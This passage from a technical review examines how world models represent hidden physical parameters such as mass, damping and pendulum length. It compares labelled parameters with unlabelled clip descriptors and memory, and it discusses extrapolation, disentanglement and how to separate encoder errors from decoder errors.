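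The team had to modify two of the systems to make them qualify. A single particle with a spring and separate horizontal and vertical damping fails the fixed-connection condition, so they added a second particle showing how the first would move without the spring. Real recordings rarely include such a counterfactual. In the bouncing-ball system, they made each ball's radius proportional to its mass. Without that link, doubling every mass would leave every bounce unchanged, so no method could recover the absolute masses.

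The disentangled and entangled models reconstructed validation trajectories about equally well. This is partly because SPARTAN's training trades spare accuracy for sparsity, but it still shows that a model can predict familiar trajectories well with an entangled code.

### Two parameters with one effect

The balls' masses illustrate a limit that applies with or without labels. If a camera records a block's acceleration but not its mass or the force on it, a force of 2 newtons on 1 kilogram looks the same as 4 newtons on 2 kilograms, because acceleration is F/m.

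Suppose we now train a labelled latent variable for mass on data in which the force is 2 or 4 newtons and the mass is 1 or 2 kilograms, with all four combinations equally common. An acceleration of 4 m/s² implies a mass of 1 kilogram, and 1 m/s² implies 2 kilograms. At 2 m/s² both masses are equally likely, so an estimate of 1.5 kilograms minimizes squared error, although it is never correct. The latent variable would explain half the variance in mass on such data, but only because the training set contains so few combinations.

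If a force of 8 newtons pushes a 4-kilogram object at test time, the acceleration is again 2 m/s², so the encoder again outputs 1.5 kilograms. The forecast is correct as long as the force stays the same, because it needs only the ratio of force to mass. If the force then changes to a known 6 newtons, a predictor that relies on the latent mass gives 4 m/s², while the true acceleration is 1.5 m/s². A known force would also have solved the original problem, since one measurement under it is enough to calculate the mass.

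The three-body experiment of Fotiadis and colleagues may include parameters that cannot be recovered separately. The accelerations depend on the masses only through K₁m₁, K₁m₂ and K₁m₃, so doubling K₁ and halving all three masses leaves the accelerations unchanged. If K₁ was the constant that varied, as described in the paper's text, the model had four labels for three recoverable quantities.

In that case one can calculate the best possible result. Let u₀ be the small relative deviation of K₁ from its midpoint, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ those of the masses, all independent with equal variance. The trajectory reveals only u₀ + u₁, u₀ + u₂ and u₀ + u₃. The best linear estimate of u₀ is a quarter of the total of these sums, and it leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The same limit applies to each mass. The highest possible correlation between a linear estimate and its parameter is therefore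 √0.75 ≈ 0.87. (With uniform ranges, a nonlinear estimate can reach 0.89.)

The published correlations, from 0.84 to 0.87, are very close to this limit. The encoder may have extracted nearly all the recoverable information, in which case a larger network or a heavier label weight would have gained almost nothing. But if K₂ varied instead, all four parameters are recoverable and the encoder extracted less than it could have. The perfect informativeness scores also suggest that K₂ varied, unless they reflect memorised training codes.

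### What predictive latents retain

Even a parameter that is recoverable in principle can be hard to find in a model's latent variables. Tan and colleagues studied this in PokeWorld, a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. Drag slows a gliding object at a rate that doesn't depend on its mass. Stiffness mainly affects the height and duration of the force peak on contact and barely changes the motion.

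They trained JEPA models without parameter labels, varying the models' inputs and prediction targets. All predicted future latent variables, and some also predicted touch or the finger's own position and velocity (proprioception). The table shows how much of each parameter's variance a linear probe recovered on held-out episodes with contact. A score near zero means the probe did no better than guessing the average.

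| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Vision, touch, proprioception | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Vision, touch, proprioception | Touch, proprioception | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Training the model to predict touch made stiffness readable, but giving it touch only as an input did not help. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss, which rewards encoding a parameter only if it changes the expected value of something the model must predict. On real robot recordings, a probe could read the current force from an untrained network that received force as an input (0.91). It could not do so after the network was trained on visual targets alone (−0.16), but it could when the training targets included force (0.88).

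The drag scores are low for a different reason. Contact hides how drag slows the object, so even a network trained directly on the sensor data to estimate drag scored only 0.41 on the same episodes. That network recovered drag almost exactly when the object glided freely. Adding drag labels to the world model's training raised the drag score during contact above 0.41, so labels can make a parameter readable when the observations contain information about it.

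Even when a probe can recover a parameter from a model, the model may predict that parameter's effect wrongly. Tan and colleagues trained another model on extra targets computed from the simulator's state, each a simple function of one parameter. A probe could then recover drag almost perfectly on glides, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's score from 0.10 to 0.48. The predicted effect of a push depended on mass 23% as strongly as it should, up from 5%, but the overall error in that prediction rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72.

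The reverse happened in the model with all inputs and targets, where drag was harder to read but the predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate. The correlation between a labelled latent variable and its parameter therefore isn't enough to tell whether the forecast uses the parameter, or uses it correctly.

Part of the problem was the forecast's training objective. The team froze the model trained with the extra targets and trained new prediction layers on top. Layers trained to predict future latent variables had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, and layers trained to predict that effect directly had an error of 0.19. Giving the true parameters to the layers that predicted latent variables barely helped.

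### Identification and extrapolation

None of these studies tested parameter values outside the training range. Both wind thicknesses appeared in training, Tan and colleagues drew their training and test objects from the same ranges, and Baumgartner and colleagues left generalisation to future work.

The theorems don't fill this gap, because they relate a model's latent variables to the true parameters only on the training distribution, and they assume the model fits that distribution perfectly. An encoder that is exact for pendulums of 1.0 to 1.5 metres is consistent with the theorems whatever it outputs for a 3-metre pendulum. The theorems don't constrain the predictor outside the training range either.

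Full identification with a known equation is the exception, provided that the search runs separately on each new trajectory. The search has no training range, so a 3-metre pendulum is no harder for it than a 1.2-metre one. Yao and colleagues point out that an encoder can learn to replace the search, and that the best such encoder also works on unseen trajectories governed by the same law. But its training loss averages over the parameters in the training data, so this guarantee covers only new trajectories with parameters from that distribution. For a longer pendulum, the search could start from the encoder's estimate and correct it.

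## Labelled parameters against unlabelled interaction clips

The identification theorems concern what a method could learn from perfect data. In practice, an engineer has to choose whether to train an encoder on measured parameter values or only on which recordings come from the same environment. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested both.

### A descriptor computed from a clip

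Their model needs a short recording of the robot acting in the test environment. A context encoder g turns this clip C, which contains 12 frames and the accompanying actions, into a list of 64 numbers called the physics descriptor. The predictor f receives the descriptor alongside the latest frames and actions. In the simplest case, with a history of one frame, training minimises

‖f(z_t, a_t, g(C)) − z_{t+1}‖²

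and adjusts both networks. No parameter value appears in this loss.

The descriptor comes to represent physics because of how Luo and colleagues choose the clip. They grouped the training episodes by their hidden parameters, so that all episodes in a group have the same setting. The clip always comes from the same group as the frames to be predicted, but from a different episode. It therefore can't reveal those frames, and it shares mainly the hidden parameters with them. At test time the model computes the descriptor once and keeps it fixed, whereas the supervised VAE infers its parameters again on every pass.

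Grouping is a weak form of supervision. *Context is Everything* (2022) motivates it with the example of a robot that picks up a new object. We know the object's properties have changed, but not whether the change is in mass, friction, roughness or size. The paper's method also learns from sets of recordings, with each set coming from one unknown environment.

Grouping cannot separate one parameter from another. In the paired-trajectory theory of Yao and colleagues, separation depends on pairs that share some parameters and differ in others, but two episodes from one group share all of them. The descriptor can therefore mix mass with friction. However, when Luo and colleagues tested eight unfamiliar centres of mass in a pushed block, they found similar descriptors for neighbouring positions and dissimilar ones for distant positions.

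### Two rivals with labels

For the first labelled model, Luo and colleagues trained a separate network with the same encoder architecture as the descriptor to estimate the parameter values from a clip, and passed the estimates to the predictor. They treat the other labelled model, which receives the true values in training and at test time, as an upper reference point.

The estimated-parameter model is the closest in the study to supervised disentanglement, but it is at a disadvantage. It shares a predictor with the other labelled model, and that predictor was trained on true parameter values, so it encounters estimation errors only at test time. In supervised disentanglement, the decoder trains on the encoder's own output and can learn to tolerate its errors.

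### Results inside the training range

The study uses four simulated tasks. In PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block whose centre of mass varies. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves with varying damping in both joints. In BeerPong, a robot bounces a ball off a table into a cup, and the damping of the bounce varies. In FetchSlide, a robot strikes a puck whose mass, surface friction and air drag all vary.

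Each task has 150 parameter settings, 135 for training and 15 for testing. The test settings come from the same ranges as the training settings, so these results concern interpolation. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches a goal image. The table gives its success rate on 75 goals per task, with DINO-WM as the world model.

| Task | No clip or parameters | Descriptor | Estimated parameters | True parameters |
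|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 53.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Reacher | 52.0% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 86.7% |
| BeerPong | 44.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 86.7% |
| FetchSlide | 26.7% | 56.0% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

The estimated-parameter model does better than the descriptor model on Reacher and FetchSlide and worse on PushT and BeerPong. Over all 300 goals, it reaches 205 and the descriptor model reaches 195. With 75 goals per task, a gap would need to be about 15 points to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the largest gap, on FetchSlide, is 13. A goal-by-goal comparison could detect smaller differences. The table has one trained model per entry, so it also doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

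The descriptor model generally predicts video better than the estimated-parameter model. Luo and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the moving objects over a full rollout. The descriptor model leads by 65.1% to 59.0% on PushT, 46.3% to 44.0% on BeerPong and 73.8% to 69.6% on FetchSlide, and trails by half a point on Reacher. On FetchSlide, unusually, the estimated-parameter model plans better even though its video is less accurate. A plan succeeds there if the puck stops within 3 centimetres of the target, so only the end of the forecast matters.

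The PushT lead also depends on forecast length. When each model predicts only the next frame from real frames, estimated parameters do slightly better, 89.3% to 88.7%.

The two labelled models have identical predictors, so comparing them shows the effect of estimation errors. On Reacher, true values raise planning success by 17 points over estimated ones, so most of the remaining error there comes from the estimator. On PushT, they raise it by less than 3 points. The descriptor beats true values on PushT in both planning and overlap, so true values aren't a strict upper bound. Unlike a centre of mass, which is given as fixed coordinates, a learned code can take whatever form is easiest for the predictor to use.

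Planning on PushT also has little room to improve, since even the true parameters raise success by only 7 points, compared with 35 to 43 on the other tasks. The state may already reveal the parameter, as in Smirnov and colleagues' point-mass simulation. They also describe cases where the parameter makes no difference, such as when a hidden wind pushes an agent that is already against a wall.

Feedback reduces the value of knowing the parameters. When Luo and colleagues let the Reacher planner observe the result and replan twice, success rose to 93.3% with the descriptor and 90.7% with estimated parameters. A model that had neither but used a history of 15 frames instead of 3 reached 96.0%.

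### Damping outside the training range

To test extrapolation, Luo and colleagues varied the damping of Reacher's first joint beyond its training range of 0.005 to 0.020 N·m·s/rad and held the second joint's damping fixed. At each damping level, they compared a model given the descriptor with one given the true parameters on 75 episodes. The model with true parameters predicts better inside the training range, but its accuracy falls sharply on both sides of it, while the descriptor model stays accurate.

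This is the study's only out-of-range test. It covers one joint in one task, evaluates predicted images but not planning, and omits the estimated-parameter model from both the main text and the appendix. The result is therefore evidence against giving a predictor parameter values outside its training range, but not evidence that an encoder trained on labels would do worse than one trained without them.

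Luo and colleagues suggest that their model learns patterns for inferring dynamics, whereas the model given true parameters overfits to "rigid scalars". Röder and colleagues offered a similar explanation for DALI's lead over true parameters. The example in the appendix is consistent with overfitting. The model with true parameters predicts the arm well up to frame 6, but the background blurs from frame 7, and the whole image is a nearly uniform blue from frame 11. If the model had only predicted the effect of damping incorrectly, the arm would still appear, but in the wrong place. The blue image suggests that the unfamiliar damping value pushed the predictor's output into a region where the decoder no longer works. Such a collapse is not inevitable, since the gravity-conditioned predictors of Liu and colleagues still responded correctly four standard deviations from their training mean.

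The descriptor's stability has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the descriptor may stay near familiar values. If the encoder responds to very high damping with the code for the highest damping in training, the predictor receives a familiar input and produces a clean image of an arm that moves somewhat too far. Most of the image is background, so this error would barely lower the image score. If so, an estimator trained on labels might be just as stable, because estimates that stop at the edge of the training range would also keep the predictor's inputs familiar.

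The descriptor may also benefit from natural variation. Clips from the same environment give slightly different descriptors, so the predictor trains on a cluster of them for each of the 135 settings. The model with true parameters trains repeatedly on the same 135 exact pairs of numbers. Adding a little noise to those numbers during training might give it the same smoothness.

Three additions to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

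- the estimated-parameter model;
- the true-parameter model with its inputs clipped to the training range;
- plain DINO-WM, which shows how well a model can score while ignoring damping altogether.

### LeMémoire's wider test

In November 2026, Pinon and colleagues tested the descriptor under many more shifts, comparing it with LeMémoire. They rebuilt the descriptor on the LeWorldModel backbone and trained it on their own environments. LeMémoire uses the agent's stored experience instead of a separate clip. Each stored transition includes the error that a predictor trained only on the standard environment would have made, which directly shows how the current environment differs from the standard one.

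Their benchmark has 82 test conditions, with 150 episodes each. Some conditions change a parameter within its training range, and others move it outside that range. A third group introduces kinds of change that were absent from training, such as a tilted table, and a fourth combines two changes. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The results table gives planning success. The models without memory were trained in the same environments as the others.

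| Task | Test conditions | No memory | Descriptor | LeMémoire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | In range | 56.3% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| | Out of range | 50.3% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| | New kinds of change | 66.5% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| | Combinations | 32.0% | 37.2% | 53.2% |
| Reacher | In range | 49.9% | 54.4% | 80.5% |
| | Out of range | 18.3% | 15.0% | 28.9% |
| | New kinds of change | 14.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
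| | Combinations | 34.3% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Cube | In range | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| | Out of range | 71.4% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| | New kinds of change | 66.4% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| | Combinations | 68.4% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

Outside the training range, the descriptor helps considerably on PushT and Cube but not on Reacher, where Luo and colleagues found it robust. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Pinon and colleagues measured planning on Reacher, used a different backbone, and changed friction, motor strength and image brightness as well as damping. Still, a forecast can evidently look intact outside the range without being accurate enough for planning.

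The PushT results also show that averaging over hidden parameters harms performance. The original LeWorldModel, trained only in the standard environment, succeeded 64.9% of the time under in-range changes. Further training on many environments without memory reduced this to 56.3%.

### Labels as a teacher

LeMémoire tests labels outside the training range more directly, because Pinon and colleagues trained the PushT model with and without the teacher code computed from the true parameters. Without the teacher, success fell by 3.7 points in range, 6.5 out of range, 4.2 under new kinds of change and 5.9 under combinations. The labels thus account for about 12% of the model's in-range gain over the version without memory, and about 30% of its out-of-range gain.

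This is one of the few results in which labels help more outside the training range than inside it. It is probably not noise, since the teacher-trained model's success rate varied by no more than 0.7 points across three training runs. But the result doesn't carry over to Cube, where models without the teacher averaged 84.0% out of range and 65.4% under new kinds of change, compared with 82.6% and 61.4% for the model with it. When Pinon and colleagues chose settings by validation success, three of their six final models used no teacher.

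*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, also uses labels to shape a code, but in two stages. First, a parameter encoder and the dynamics model train together on the simulator's true parameter values. Then both are frozen, and a context encoder learns to reproduce the parameter code from recorded states and actions. LeMémoire's predictor instead trains on both codes at once, so it can adjust to errors in the inferred code.

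The LeMémoire codes also show that encoders of this kind can register values outside their training range. On PushT, the codes for friction, damping, inertia and the strength of the pusher's controller continue to move in a consistent direction beyond the training values. That model had the teacher. The Reacher model did not, but its codes still put eight degrees of table tilt in the correct order, although the tilt never varied in training. Codes that order values correctly may still not provide accurate measurements of them. A linear probe fitted on the other PushT environments explained 84% of the variance in damping but none of the variance in friction.

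Changing the code alone also changed the forecast in the right direction. Pinon and colleagues moved the PushT code step by step from its value in the standard environment to its value in a changed one, keeping the starting state and commands fixed. In three environments, including one with the pusher's gain doubled, moving the code all the way more than halved the typical error in the block's predicted final position. Random changes of the same size gave worse forecasts.

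### When context makes a forecast worse

A clip from the wrong environment can be worse than no clip. Pinon and colleagues gave the PushT model memories from a different environment in the same test group. Success under combined changes fell from 53.2% to 19.8%, compared with 40.0% for an empty memory. Outside the training range, the wrong memory did slightly better than an empty one (60.9% against 56.4%). The wrong memory tended to help when the two environments' codes pointed in similar directions.

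*Scaling to Adapt*, also from November 2026, studies what information a model takes from its context. In its main environment, MechanismGrid, an agent moves through a maze under hidden rules, such as a wind or a rotation of all commands. The models were trained on nine rules, each applied alone, and tested on predicting movement under ten unseen pairs of rules. Their context contained up to 256 transitions from random actions, with no labels for the rules. The table shows the effect of changing only the context.

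| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same maze | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different maze | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same maze | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions shifted to the wrong records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One record repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The rules make a large difference and the maze makes almost none, so the model is using the consequences of actions rather than the appearance of the scene.

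Average accuracy hides a failure on one held-out rule, a gate that blocks horizontal moves in every even row. With 256 transitions of context, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But accuracy on the moves that the gate should block fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model usually predicted that the agent would pass through.

The model seems to have treated the gated maze as an ordinary one. Blocked moves made up 507 of the 4,096 test queries, so accuracy on the rest must have been about 99.6%, and a model that ignored the gate would score almost exactly this. If blocked moves were as common in the context as in the test, the model used the familiar rule even though about 30 of the 256 context records showed the gate blocking a move.

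*Context and Diversity Matter* distinguishes environment recognition, where a model identifies an environment like those in training, from environment learning, where it learns a new one. The gate result looks like recognition of the wrong environment. A physics descriptor that stays near values seen in training would be the continuous version of this error, but it would do less harm because nearby damping values produce similar motion.

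Context did help with some true extrapolation. In PointMass, where the agent steers a mass, the models were trained at force gains of −3, −2, 2 and 3 (a negative gain reverses the force). At a gain of 4, context raised the share of goals reached from 10% to 53%, and at −4 from 22% to 48%.

However, a model trained without parameter values can still overfit to the dynamics in its training data. In five of six MechanismGrid runs, prediction error on unseen pairs rose late in training while error on the trained rules kept falling. In one run, error on unseen pairs rose by 22% while error on the trained rules fell by 27%. Context raised the share of goals the agent reached by as much as 46 percentage points, but with more training compute this gain fell to 27 points. These results weaken the contrast that Luo and colleagues draw.

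### What labels, groups and exploration cost

The encoders trained with labels and with grouping have about the same requirements at test time. The parameter estimator needs the same 12-frame clip as the descriptor, and on PushT each model takes 7.8 milliseconds to process the clip and predict a frame. The two encoders therefore differ in their training data. Only the true-parameter model requires someone to measure the test environment.

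A simulator can supply both labels and groupings automatically. On real robots, grouping requires only a record of which episodes took place under the same conditions, which is easy to keep when one robot handles one object for an afternoon. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is much harder for video collected in the wild. Labelling requires someone to know which properties matter and to measure them, and some properties, such as joint damping, are hard to measure.

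Once the data are grouped, though, each group needs only one measurement. The four tasks in *PhysiCalWorld* have between 3,000 and 36,000 episodes each, but 135 measurements would be enough to label every training episode. That is close to the hundred labels that often sufficed in Locatello and colleagues' image experiments. For a property like mass, labelling may add little work once a dataset is grouped. This doesn't apply to video whose conditions nobody recorded, where grouping is already the difficult part.

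Exploration also takes time and may need a trained policy. A block's centre of mass can't be inferred from a clip without contact, so Luo and colleagues used a trained policy to collect PushT clips, while random actions were enough for the other tasks. Pinon and colleagues estimated that gathering as much context beforehand as LeMémoire accumulates while working would take about 7 minutes per PushT environment, and the two approaches were almost equally successful. Much less context may be enough, since one earlier episode gave at least four fifths of the improvement in predicted pushes in four environments.

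Stored context also goes out of date when the environment changes. In a PushT environment that changed every 25 episodes, the success rate was 56.8% when the memory kept everything and 66.3% when it kept only the last 50 transitions.

Evidence from real robots is limited. Pinon and colleagues know of no large robot video dataset with labelled changes in a robot's own dynamics, so they treated each scene in the DROID dataset as a separate environment. Memory from the same scene reduced the prediction error for the wrist camera by 1.3%, and memory from another scene raised it by 0.7%.

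Labels make errors easier to trace, an advantage that success rates don't capture. The estimator's output has units, so engineers can compare it with the true damping, then substitute the true value and see whether the forecast improves. In the Reacher results, this substitution showed that estimation was the weak point. When a forecast from a physics descriptor is wrong, there is no correct descriptor to substitute, so it is much harder to tell whether the encoder or the predictor failed.

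## Image experiments that separate encoder failure from decoder failure

A bad pendulum forecast can occur because the encoder estimated the length incorrectly or because the predictor used the length incorrectly, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. With still images, researchers can test the encoder and decoder separately. They can give the encoder an unfamiliar image and compare its estimates with the known factors, or give the decoder a correct code and inspect the image it produces.

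### A robot finger and a cube in new colours

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of a million simulated images and 1,809 photographs of a robot finger and a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. Seven factors determine each image: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour.

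The team trained 1,080 VAEs, using 108 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each. Half of the models trained on single images without labels. The other half trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no labels identifying the factor or its value. Only training on pairs produced fully disentangled codes.

The team trained all the encoders on the same eight cube colours, then froze them and trained regression models to estimate the other six factors from the encoders' codes. The table shows which colours were new at each stage and how strongly higher disentanglement scores correlated with lower regression error.

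| Encoder trained on | Regression trained on | Tested on | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colours | One to four of the eight | The rest of the eight | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| Eight colours | All eight | Four new colours | Weaker for trees |
| Eight colours | All eight | Photographs of the real robot | Minor at best |

Disentanglement thus helped when the colours were new only to the regression model, but had little effect when they were also new to the encoder. This makes sense because a regression model that estimates the cube's position from a disentangled code can ignore the latent variable for colour. If the code mixes colour with position, a new colour shifts the estimate. Boosted trees benefit most because they split the data on one latent variable at a time, whereas a neural network can learn to separate colour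 from position in a mixed code.

The correlation doesn't prove that disentanglement caused the better transfer. Nearly all the unlabelled models had lower disentanglement scores than every model trained on pairs, so some other effect of training on pairs could be responsible. Comparing only the models trained on pairs would reduce this problem.

Dittadi's thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022), describes how the models failed when the encoder received an image of a cube in a new colour. They reconstructed the cube in a colour from training and often got its rotation wrong, even though that rotation had appeared in training. This happened whatever the degree of disentanglement.

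Schott and colleagues found a narrower failure in over 2,000 models, whose estimates were wrong for the factor outside its training range but still fairly accurate for the other factors. The cube's rotation may be particularly fragile, since it changes few pixels and was among the hardest factors for Dittadi and colleagues' models to capture.

Adding noise to the training images made the encoders considerably more robust to new colours and to photographs, but made no difference when the encoder's inputs were familiar. The regression models trained with noise located the cube in real photographs, on average, to within 5% of its range on each axis.

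The less favourable results are the relevant ones for a world model, because its encoder and predictor usually train on the same trajectories, so a new value of gravity is new to both. The regression models also never had to estimate the colour, the only factor that had changed, whereas a model that forecasts a pendulum's motion can't ignore a change in its length.

### Factors that move together

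Simulators usually vary each parameter independently, but real recordings may not. A delivery robot might carry its heaviest loads only on rough warehouse floors, for instance. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study such correlations in images. They drew pairs of factors c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

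exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α matches the two factors' scales and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table gives results for object size and viewing angle in images of simple 3D scenes. The score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the code, so lower is better.

| Factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
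| Other pairs (median) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Size and angle, after repair with 100 labels | 0.17 | 0.10 | – | – |

The effect was much smaller on two other datasets. On images of flat shapes, for example, the strongest correlation gave a score of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for other pairs.

A VAE's prior encourages this mixing because it treats the latent variables as independent. If one variable encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would assign probability to every combination, including those absent from the data. The model can fit the data better by using one variable for position along the line of correlation and another for deviation from it. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a model with an independent prior can match correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

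A trained model could be repaired by finding the two latent variables that encoded the correlated factors and fitting a linear regression from these to the true values. A hundred labelled images were enough, and 10,000 reduced the score only slightly further, to 0.15 at the strongest correlation. This repair can fail if the factors are mixed across more than two latent variables or if a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often prevented the mixing.

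One of the entangled models could still reconstruct objects whose combination of size and angle had practically zero probability in training. A decoder can therefore reconstruct some new combinations without a disentangled code.

### Perfect coordinates and a failing decoder

The reverse can also happen. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed the encoder and gave a decoder perfectly disentangled inputs, with separate units for the x and y coordinates. The decoder had to draw a blurred spot (a Gaussian bump) at that position in a 28 × 28 image.

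The training data left out every position in a central square. The network still saw each value of x and each value of y, so the experiment tested whether it could generalize by composing familiar values into new positions. This failed for every input format the team tried, and for both convolutional and fully connected networks.

The networks typically drew several bumps, in places that matched one of the two coordinates. For a held-out position, the output was roughly

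D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

where D is the decoder and x̄ and ȳ are averages of the training inputs for each coordinate. The network had apparently memorised images with the right x and images with the right y, and added them together. The correct image needs the overlap of the two conditions.

To see where the coordinates became mixed, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responds to small changes in x and in y. Let J_x and J_y be these responses, each a list with one number per unit. The score is

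1 − |J_x · J_y| / (|J_x|² + |J_y|²)

The score is 1 when the two responses are at right angles and ½ when they are identical. In the convolutional networks, it fell gradually from layer to layer. The task doesn't require this drop, because the effects of moving the bump sideways and upwards are exactly at right angles in a correct image, away from the edges.

In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, Pokel and Grewe (2026) reproduced the failure. They also found that the ratio of error on held-out positions to error on familiar positions rose as they added layers to the convolutional decoder.

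Mixing between layers can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten "4" at any angle except those between 160° and 200°. Angle was the only factor, so there was nothing to mix, and the internal codes stayed smooth. The network still failed in the gap, where it drew a faded blend of the images at 160° and 200°.

### Two remedies for the decoder

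Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the bump decoder generalise. Both led the network to represent each coordinate separately in image space before combining them.

The first gave every value of x and every value of y its own 28 × 28 map, and penalised complicated maps. One penalty favoured maps built from few components, and the other discouraged variation within each component. With these penalties, the maps developed stripes aligned with the coordinates. Without them, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The first penalty alone slightly reduced the error on new positions. The second alone reduced it a lot but raised the error on familiar positions. Together they gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

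The second remedy added images of single stripes to the training data, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given an unseen pair of coordinates, and adding some bumps taught it to keep only the intersection. The number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly with the cube of the image's width when the network trained on bumps alone, but in proportion to the width when stripes were added.

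These remedies suit this task unusually well because a Gaussian bump is exactly a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one. Few physical forecasts factor this way. For example, a pendulum's angle at a later time is not a function of gravity times a function of length, even though its frequency √(g/ℓ) is.

Training on isolated factors also worked less well in a test with dynamics. Pokel and Grewe trained networks to predict the accelerations of five bodies under one force at a time, such as gravity or drag, then tested them on combined forces. The errors of standard networks rose substantially, even though accelerations from separate forces add up. Their own network, which assembles its weights for each input from a library of small reusable parts, kept its error low.

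### What a reconstruction can hide

A model can draw an image badly even when it has encoded it correctly. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, withheld half the rotations of a heart shape from a model that encodes objects separately. The model seemed to recognise the heart and its rotation but drew it badly. They suspected that the decoder had never learned to draw details such as the heart's dip at the withheld angles.

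They tested this with shapes made of five squares, which share the same edges and corners. A simplified version of the model now drew the withheld rotations well, but a classifier trained on its codes identified 97.7% of shapes at familiar rotations and only 49.9% at withheld ones. A model can therefore draw good pictures from codes that another network can't read correctly.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) argues that reconstructions are not enough to show what an encoder represents. It tested existing disentanglement methods by classifying new combinations directly from the codes, and they mostly did poorly.

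Replacing one part of a model is more informative. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) describes replacing the encoder in image generators. The original encoder turned a description of the scene into a code and was trained jointly with the generator. The replacement, which was trained on labels and then frozen, was more disentangled but improved accuracy on unseen combinations only marginally, so the main weakness was probably elsewhere in the model.

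### Two ways for a supervised latent to fail

None of these image studies tested a world model with supervised latents, so applying their results to one is an inference. A supervised latent can fail outside the training range because the encoder estimates the new parameter incorrectly, as Schott and colleagues' results suggest. It can also fail because the predictor produces the wrong output from a correct value, as the bump decoder did, and more accurate labels would not fix that. These two failures correspond to the encoder and predictor terms in Wang and colleagues' error bound.

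The rotated "4" suggests one form that misuse could take. If a predictor blended the forecasts for two familiar pendulums with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, small swings would follow

½(cos ω₁t + cos ω₂t) = cos(½(ω₁ + ω₂)t) · cos(½(ω₁ − ω₂)t)

If the decoder blended two forecasts, the pendulum would swing at a plausible frequency, but its swings would shrink as the forecasts drifted out of step. A frictionless pendulum's swings never shrink, so this would be a warning sign. The decoder in Fotiadis and colleagues' interpolation experiment forecast reasonably well from codes between those of the shortest and longest pendulums, so blending isn't inevitable.

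### Replacing the inferred value with the true one

Researchers can find out whether the encoder or the predictor has failed by running the same forecast twice, once with the inferred parameter and once with the true value. If using the true value sharply reduces the error, the encoder was the main problem. If the error stays high, the predictor can't use the correct value. When the data come from a simulator, researchers can also run the simulator with the inferred value, which shows how much error the encoder would cause with a perfect predictor.

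Suppose a pendulum is 2 metres long, the encoder infers 1.7 metres, and the predictor calculates the period from the inferred length, using the straight line that is exact at 1.0 and 1.5 metres. The table shows the error in the predicted period.

| Predictor | Inferred length (1.7 m) | True length (2 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line rule | 0.20 s too short | 0.07 s too long |
| Exact law | 0.22 s too short | No error |

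Replacing the encoder's length estimate with the true length removes most of the error, so the encoder is the bigger problem. Correcting only the predictor makes the forecast slightly worse, because the encoder's and predictor's errors partly cancel. An engineer who tried only the second correction would wrongly conclude that the predictor was fine.

Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared estimated and true damping on Reacher, but they tested only damping values inside the training range.

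If a supervised VAE's encoder infers the parameters again every ten steps, the test must replace them with the true values on every pass, using the same scale as in training. It helps to try this first on trajectories within the training range. If the error rises there, the predictor has probably adapted to the encoder's mistakes, and a poor result outside that range would be hard to interpret.

A second check is to insert a wrong but familiar length. If the forecast barely changes, the predictor must be getting the length from somewhere else, such as the unlabelled latents or, in the supervised RSSM, the deterministic memory h_t. Inserting the true length will then reveal little.

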